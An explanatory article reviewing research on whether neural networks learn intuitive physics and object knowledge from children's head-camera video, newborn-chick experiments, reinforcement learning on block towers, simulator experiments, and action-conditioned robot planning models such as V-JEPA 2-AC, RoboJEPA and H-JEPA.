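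BabyLM, a yearly competition, tests what models can learn from a realistic amount of text. Its main divisions limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. In 2024, it also had a division for models that learn from text and images, but no entry beat the organizers' baseline models, so adding pictures doesn't automatically make language learning more efficient. The 2025 competition added a division in which a model can learn from another model's feedback, a simple stand-in for a parent who responds to what a child says.

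### Does a child's view teach intuitive physics?

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of SAYCam video, without sound. They tested it on the main part of IntPhys 2 and compared it with three existing models:

| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
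| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| People | – | 96% |

Su and colleagues say that the children's video amounts to 0.01% of what V-JEPA 2 trained on, but by their own figures (472 / 1,730,000) it is closer to 0.03%. V-JEPA 2 had more than 3,600 times as much video and scored 2 points higher, a difference of about ten pairs out of 506.

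You could take this to mean that a child's view is as good as the internet, or that neither is any use. The scores don't support either conclusion. All four are within the range that guessing would usually give, even though the researchers used whichever context length gave each model its best score. If a test is too hard for every model, it can't show which of them had the better training. (Imagine comparing two beginners' French by asking them both to translate Proust.)

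Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and suggest adding information about how the child moved. That may be right, but these results don't rule out that children's video helps. SAYCam also captures only a small part of what the children saw, and the researchers trained their model for fewer steps than the original V-JEPA.

### Predicting the next instant

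Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, with a different kind of model and a much easier test. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from another frame 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, then predicts the missing pixels in the later frame.

The model has to get what everything looks like from the first frame, because the few visible patches can't show it all. It uses the patches to tell how things have moved. If one patch shows that the corner of a book has shifted left, the model can predict where the rest of the book has gone.

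After training, researchers can use the model to find which parts of a picture belong to the same object. They move a single patch and have the model predict the rest of the scene. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the same object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. The method is "zero-shot", meaning that the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

To test intuitive physics, Aw and colleagues made 100 pairs of pictures of a hand and one or two objects on a table. For example, the hand pushes one object into another, or pulls away whatever an object is resting on. The model gets the first picture, the hand's new position and a few patches from the edges to show that the camera hasn't moved. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what really happened than to the first picture.

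A ZWM trained on the 868 hours of BabyView got nearly everything right in most categories. V-JEPA 2 did too when trained on its usual video, but not when trained on BabyView. This suggests that how efficiently a model learns from a child's recordings depends on its training method. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers compared pixels for ZWM and learned summaries for V-JEPA 2.

A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when the researchers trained it in a single pass through the recordings, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within each day or a shorter period. So at least this kind of model doesn't need many passes over shuffled recordings.

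The physics test is lenient, since a prediction can be quite inaccurate and still be closer to the outcome than to the starting picture. It also leaves out object permanence. Aw and colleagues say that tests with hidden objects mainly measure memory, and their model works with only two frames. That's reasonable for their purposes, but it means that ZWM's near-perfect score and V-JEPA's 50% on IntPhys 2 measure quite different things.

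### What the models say about innate knowledge

One argument for the core knowledge hypothesis is that what infants see is too limited and messy for them to have learned so much about objects by themselves. This argument gets weaker if a network learns the same thing from a similar amount of a child's video. Vong and colleagues similarly say that many theories of word learning assumed special machinery partly because learning words seemed too hard without it. Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped create SAYCam, told Scientific American that their study had changed her mind about this.

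But the networks don't start from nothing either. With ZWM, researchers chose what to hide during training, and a version that hid equal parts of both frames did much worse. They also wrote the procedures for extracting information from the model. The procedure for finding objects uses the rule that things moving together belong together, which is close to what core knowledge researchers think infants start with. Aw and colleagues accept that this is a form of innateness. They propose that infants may be born with a way of learning and some simple procedures, and learn about objects from experience.

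In 2022, Piloto and colleagues gave a model called PLATO a head start by training it on simulated videos in which every object was already marked out and tracked from frame to frame. PLATO summarized each object separately and learned to predict what the objects would do next. Its predictions were less accurate for impossible events than for possible ones in all five categories tested, including solidity. It could learn this from as little as 28 hours of video. Similar models that summarized the picture as a whole did much worse.

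V-JEPA gets no such help, and there is little evidence that it has learned solidity. But its training also differed from PLATO's. PLATO trained on videos from the same simulator as its main tests, while V-JEPA had to transfer what it learned from ordinary video. Comparing PLATO with the models that summarized the whole picture gives better evidence that having separate objects helps, because those models trained on the same videos as PLATO. Still, a learner may not need to be given objects, since it might find them by itself, as ZWM partly does.

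The benefit seems smaller for learning words. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave a model a built-in tendency to divide SAYCam scenes into objects and follow them over time. Their model scored 2.6 points higher than Vong and colleagues' model on a 15-word version of the four-picture test.

When a model learns something from a child's recordings, we know that the information is there and that some learner can extract it. The child may have learned it another way. For intuitive physics, timing is also a problem. Infants seem to expect objects to be solid at about 2.5 months, but the SAYCam recordings begin at six months and the BabyView recordings at about five. The models therefore learn from the view of children who can already pass some of the tests and, in many cases, crawl and pick things up.

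The comparison with children would be more convincing if models made the same mistakes or learned things in the same order. Hasson's vocabulary curves are a start, though very different learners could produce similar curves. ZWM learned to judge depth first, after about 5% of training, and to divide scenes into objects last, after about 70%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test is, and that nobody has matching tests for children yet.

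### Chicks that saw the wrong physics

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, which they can't do with a human baby. A chick becomes attached to the first moving object it sees and tries to stay close to it, so its movements show where the chick expects the object to be.

In 2011, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara made such an object disappear and gave chicks a choice of two screens, only one of which was big enough to hide it. The chicks went to the bigger screen, even when the researchers had never let them touch the object.

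In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised chicks in chambers where screens showed a virtual world. For some chicks, objects always jumped to a different place while out of sight. These chicks saw this happen thousands of times, yet they still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they were, just like chicks raised with normal objects. That's hard to explain if chicks learn object permanence from what they see, since these chicks had seen only evidence against it.

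A chick's experience may, however, be enough for learning to recognize an object from new angles. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) simulated what a chick would see in one of these chambers and trained networks on it. The networks learned this skill, as the chicks do.

The chick results are strong evidence that an animal's brain can develop object permanence without learning it from examples, but they don't show that human brains do. Natural selection may have favored inborn object permanence more strongly in chicks, because a chick has to keep up with its mother soon after hatching, while a human baby doesn't need to find anything for itself for months.

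## Does acting on the world improve a model's grasp of physics?

Models can learn from recorded robot actions how a movement affects nearby objects, and robots can use the models' predictions to plan simple tasks. There is much less evidence that what a model learns by acting carries over to new situations. In one comparison, vision-language models that learned to stack blocks by trial and error did no better overall on related tasks than models that learned from correct answers.

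### Two boxes that look the same

Two closed boxes sit on trolleys that roll almost without friction. They look identical, but one has a mass of 1 kg and the other 3 kg. You can't tell which is heavier from a photograph, but you can find out by pushing them, because acceleration is force divided by mass. A push of 6 newtons accelerates the light box at 6 m/s² and the heavy one at 2 m/s².

Watching someone else push the boxes is less informative, because a box that speeds up slowly may be heavy or may have been pushed gently. Watching can even mislead you. If warehouse workers always push heavy boxes harder, so that every box moves at the same speed, a model trained on video of them could learn that weight makes no difference. Acting lets you change one thing yourself and see what changes as a result, instead of only seeing which events tend to follow others.

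Children often experiment on objects, for instance by banging a toy that seemed to pass through a wall. The hypothesis for AI is that acting should help a model learn rules that work in new situations, rather than the coincidences it might learn from only watching.

### Stacking blocks by trial and error

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested this mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026). They gave it simulated pictures of towers of two to four blocks, with one block out of place. The model had to say whether the tower was stable in some tasks, and in others give one or two numbers that would move the stray block to the best position.

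One group of models learned by trial and error. For each picture, the model produced 16 answers, and training favoured the ones that earned higher rewards. If d is the block's distance from the best position, the reward for moving the top block was

20e^(−d²) if the tower was stable, or 2e^(−d²) − 2 if it wasn't

A perfect move earns 20. At d = 1, a stable tower earns 7.4 and an unstable one −1.3. The other group learned from examples of correct answers, without trying anything. After 10,000 training steps, these were some of the results:

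| Trained to | Tested on | Trial and error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | The same task | 94% | 97% |
| Judge stability | Photographs of real towers | 60% | 59% |
| Centre the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centre the top block | Moving a block on the floor sideways | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Move a block from the floor onto the tower | The same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
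| Move a block from the floor onto the tower | Moving it sideways only | 5.4 | 19.3 |

The percentages are accuracy, and guessing would get 50%. The other figures are average rewards out of 20. In the last row, the trial-and-error model often gave two numbers when the task asked for one. Its valid answers averaged 12.8.

Both groups of models mastered the task they were trained on, but neither did reliably well on the other tasks. A model that could centre a block on top of a tower couldn't line up a block on the floor, although the second task differs mainly in how far the block has to move. Models trained to centre the top block did become somewhat better at judging stability. The paper gives two different figures for the models trained by trial and error, 62% and 79%, and 62% for the other group, so it's unclear whether trial and error helped more.

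A few results were more encouraging. After learning to centre blocks, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed fewer examples to learn to judge stability, so some of what it had learned transferred. When the researchers trained this model on one task and then another, it could still do both if it had learned by trial and error, but it quickly got worse at the first if it had been trained on correct answers.

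The model's experience of acting was limited, though. In the main experiment, it gave an answer and received a score but never saw the tower fall, whereas a child who puts a block too near the edge sees which way it tips. The researchers also tried a version in which the model saw pictures of the results of two earlier moves before choosing the last one. It learned this task too, but couldn't then do the single-picture version. The study is good evidence that trial and error with a score isn't enough for small models like these. It is weaker evidence about what a model could learn from long experience of seeing what its own actions do.

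### Choosing experiments

Another way to test the value of acting is to give a model a physical question that it can't answer without an experiment. Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMent*, put language models in charge of a physics simulator with 26 tools for applying forces, moving objects, advancing time and taking measurements. The models work entirely in text. One task is to find which sphere is hollow. If two spheres roll down a ramp at angle θ without slipping, their accelerations are:

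- Solid sphere: (5/7) g sin θ
- Thin hollow sphere: (3/5) g sin θ

The solid sphere accelerates about 19% faster, whatever the spheres weigh, so a model can find the hollow one by releasing both and measuring how far they get.

There are 105 scenes like this. The researchers limited each model to between 5 and 20 rounds of reasoning and tool use, and told it the limit in advance. These are the scores for five of the seven models:

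| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4% | 37.1% | 46.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 42.3% | 40.5% |

Gemini improved from 31 correct scenes to 70. GPT-5.5 did best with only five rounds, but its scores differed by at most three scenes, so the extra rounds probably made no difference.

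Gemini's gain may have more to do with experimental skill than with understanding physics. A run that reaches the round limit without an answer counts as wrong, so when limited to five rounds, Gemini may have lost marks because it was still measuring. Other mistakes came from stopping too early. In one scene, a model was supposed to tilt a slope until an object slid, but it reported the slope's current angle instead.

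Chan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying out a long procedure, because scores were lowest on scenes that involve one physical concept but need many steps. GPT-5.5 averaged 37% on these and Gemini 15%. But GPT-5.5 averaged 67% and Gemini 58% on scenes that need many steps and several concepts, so the length of the procedure can't be the whole explanation. The particular topics, such as ladders and torque, may matter too.

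Models can also answer some questions using school physics. DeepSeek R1 averaged 48.5%, close to the top, although only about half of the numerical claims in its reasoning came from the simulator. *PhysMent* also doesn't train the models, so it can't show whether experimenting improves their grasp of physics. You could test that by comparing a model that chooses its own experiments with one that is given the same measurements.

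### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned by watching video. To make a version that a robot could plan with, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) froze the model's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The predictor receives the summary of each frame, the position of the robot's hand and the hand's next movement, and predicts the summary of the next frame. The paper calls this version V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

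To plan, the system needs a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in the robot's grip. It then works like this:

1. The encoder summarizes the goal photograph and the current camera image.
2. Software draws several hundred random movements of the hand.
3. The predictor predicts the summary that would follow each one.
4. Software measures how far each prediction is from the goal, and keeps the movements that come closest.
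5. It draws new movements similar to those, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot makes the best movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The distance in step 4 has the same form as V-JEPA's surprise measure:

E(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

Here a is the movement, s the hand's position, z the summary of the current image, P the predictor and z_g the summary of the goal. The predictions don't have to be exact, because the robot replans after every movement. In one reaching task, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half the correct length.

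The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that weren't in its training video. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded movements, and with a version of the video generator Cosmos that they had trained to predict the results of robot actions:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos (one laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
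| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 10 trials per laboratory. Cosmos also took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two extra photographs of intermediate stages, so the robot had less planning to do. They also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

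V-JEPA 2-AC is a world model in LeCun's sense, because it predicts what an action will do. But its success doesn't show that learning from actions improved its intuitive physics. The encoder was frozen, so it still represented objects the way it had learned to from watching, and the original V-JEPA 2 often stopped predicting a ball soon after it went out of sight.

### More data and more practice

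A larger successor offers better evidence that models can learn about objects from actions. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of many sizes on about 6,700 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. All of them used the same frozen encoder, so any differences came from the predictors. In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in this order as the amount of computation used in training increased:

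| Ability | Computation needed (operations) |
|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | About 10²⁰ |
| Do so while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Go around an obstacle | About 10²¹ |
| Push an object towards a target | About 10²² |

The pushing task is the most informative about physics. The robot's hand starts and ends in the same place, so the goal image differs from the starting image only in the object's position. To succeed, the model has to predict that pushing the object will move it. The test is lenient, since any movement towards the target counts.

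In tests on a real robot, the largest model was given one photograph of the final state and succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. Zholus and colleagues didn't train a version on the same videos without the actions, so their results can't show how much the actions helped.

How a model represents a scene also matters. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which predicts in terms of separate objects, succeeded in 86% of 108 planning cases with a robot arm, compared with 35% for V-JEPA 2.1. Some of that gain came from a better predictor, which raised V-JEPA 2.1's own score to 58%.

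In all these cases, the model learned from movements that someone or something else had chosen. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) let a robot practise by itself. The system, RS-JEPA, started from V-JEPA 2-AC and made 360 practice attempts on a real arm. Its successes rose from 26 to 64 out of 120 trials. In one task, the robot learned to move a cup out of the way before opening a drawer.

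Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. The ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC also got 360 attempts, which the researchers used to update it with a standard method, but it succeeded only 24 times. Some of what RS-JEPA learned was about what its own arm can do, which is useful but different from knowing how objects behave. Before one task, the researchers halved how far the arm could move at each step, which doesn't affect the objects' physics. RS-JEPA succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, and a rival planner in 3.

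### Planning at several levels

Planning one small movement at a time works badly when the goal is far away. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, worked with universities on a model that plans at several levels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested it in Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a place shown in a picture. The top level makes a rough plan, and the first stage of that plan becomes the goal for the level below. The bottom level chooses the leg movements.

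With one level, the robot reached the goal in 18% of trials. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, but a fourth lowered it to 63%. *CriticJEPA* (2026) later measured success rates of 68% and 75% for H-JEPA on two sets of maze tasks, which seems to support the result.

Part of the gain came from the higher levels' summaries, which mostly leave out the robot's legs and keep its location. These levels have to predict further ahead, where the legs are unpredictable. The bottom level's summary includes the position of the legs, which changes all the time. In most of the maze, the distance to the goal measured with that summary was nearly constant and gave the planner little guidance. When the researchers planned with only the bottom level of a two-level model but measured distance with the upper level's summary, the success rate was 31%.

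This is an improvement in planning and doesn't show that the model understands objects better. In another simulated environment, the higher levels also lost track of an object that moved independently and sometimes jumped at random. That did no harm there, but a robot that had to avoid the object would need to account for it when planning. Using three levels also worked poorly for pushing a T-shaped block, probably because there were too few long training clips. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues have only compared planned paths with recorded ones.

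### Trying things out in a generated world

An agent could also practise inside a video generator. In *PAN 2*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which a language model, Kimi-K3, writes what should happen after an action and a video generator then shows it. They checked its videos for qualities such as physical consistency, objects persisting out of sight, and actions happening in the right order. PAN 2 passed 84.5% of the checks, while five other models passed between 61.3% and 87.2%.

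PAN 2 did much worse on whole plans. The researchers gave it everyday chores with three to six steps (4.6 on average), such as picking up a hammer, turning around and putting it in a box. PAN 2 showed 75.1% of the steps correctly but only 34.0% of the plans from start to finish, which was still the best result of the six models. If each step had an independent 75.1% chance of success, about 27% of plans (0.751^4.6) would succeed, so errors that build up over the steps can explain most of the gap.

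In one demonstration, an AI agent had to get a ball out of a tube with a red cap at one end and a blue cap at the other. The text given to PAN 2 said the red cap was glued on, but the agent didn't know this. The agent proposed an action, watched the resulting video and tried again. It pulled and twisted the red cap, wrongly concluded from one video that the cap had come off, and removed the blue cap on its sixth attempt.

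As with pushing the two boxes, the agent had to act to find out something it couldn't see. But the researchers had written that fact into the simulation. If a simulation's physics is wrong, an agent will learn the mistake. PAN 2 showed an egg bouncing off a single layer of bubble wrap as if it had landed on something much softer. Much of what PAN 2 gets right seems to depend on the language model. Without it, the video generator passed 45.1% of the checks and completed none of the plans.

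### Touch and force

V-JEPA 2-AC receives camera images and the position of its robot hand, but no touch signal. It couldn't easily learn the difference between the two boxes even by pushing them, because its actions are changes in the hand's position. If the hand moves 5 cm against either box, the box moves about 5 cm. A force sensor would show that the heavy box takes more force to get moving.

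Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese company Shengshu Technology, says in the *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) article on world models that internet video can teach a model that cups don't float upwards, but you need data from robots to find out whether a particular grip will slip or a particular force will break something. Such data is scarce and expensive. According to the same article, the industry hasn't agreed on whether world models should include touch and force, or on how to match these signals to video. The robot results above come from systems without touch sensors, so they don't show how much touch would help.

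### Learning words by acting

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan and colleagues trained a robot arm to learn words together with actions and tested whether it could combine familiar verbs and nouns in new ways. For example, a robot that has learned to push a red block and grasp a green one might have to push the green one. The robot did better on new combinations when its training included more verbs and nouns.

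In that study, the robot learned from examples. In a follow-up, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots explored on their own, and their success rate on actions they hadn't learned rose from nearly 25% to 85% as the range of combinations grew. The researchers argue that curiosity-driven exploration works better than learning from examples when there is little training data.

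The rise from 25% to 85% comes from comparing robots that had explored smaller and larger sets of combinations, so it isn't evidence that acting helps. Variety also seems to help models that only watch. Kang and colleagues' video generators made far fewer mistakes with new combinations of objects after training on more combinations. To measure what acting adds, researchers would have to give another model the same words and video, recorded while the robot explored, without letting it choose any actions.
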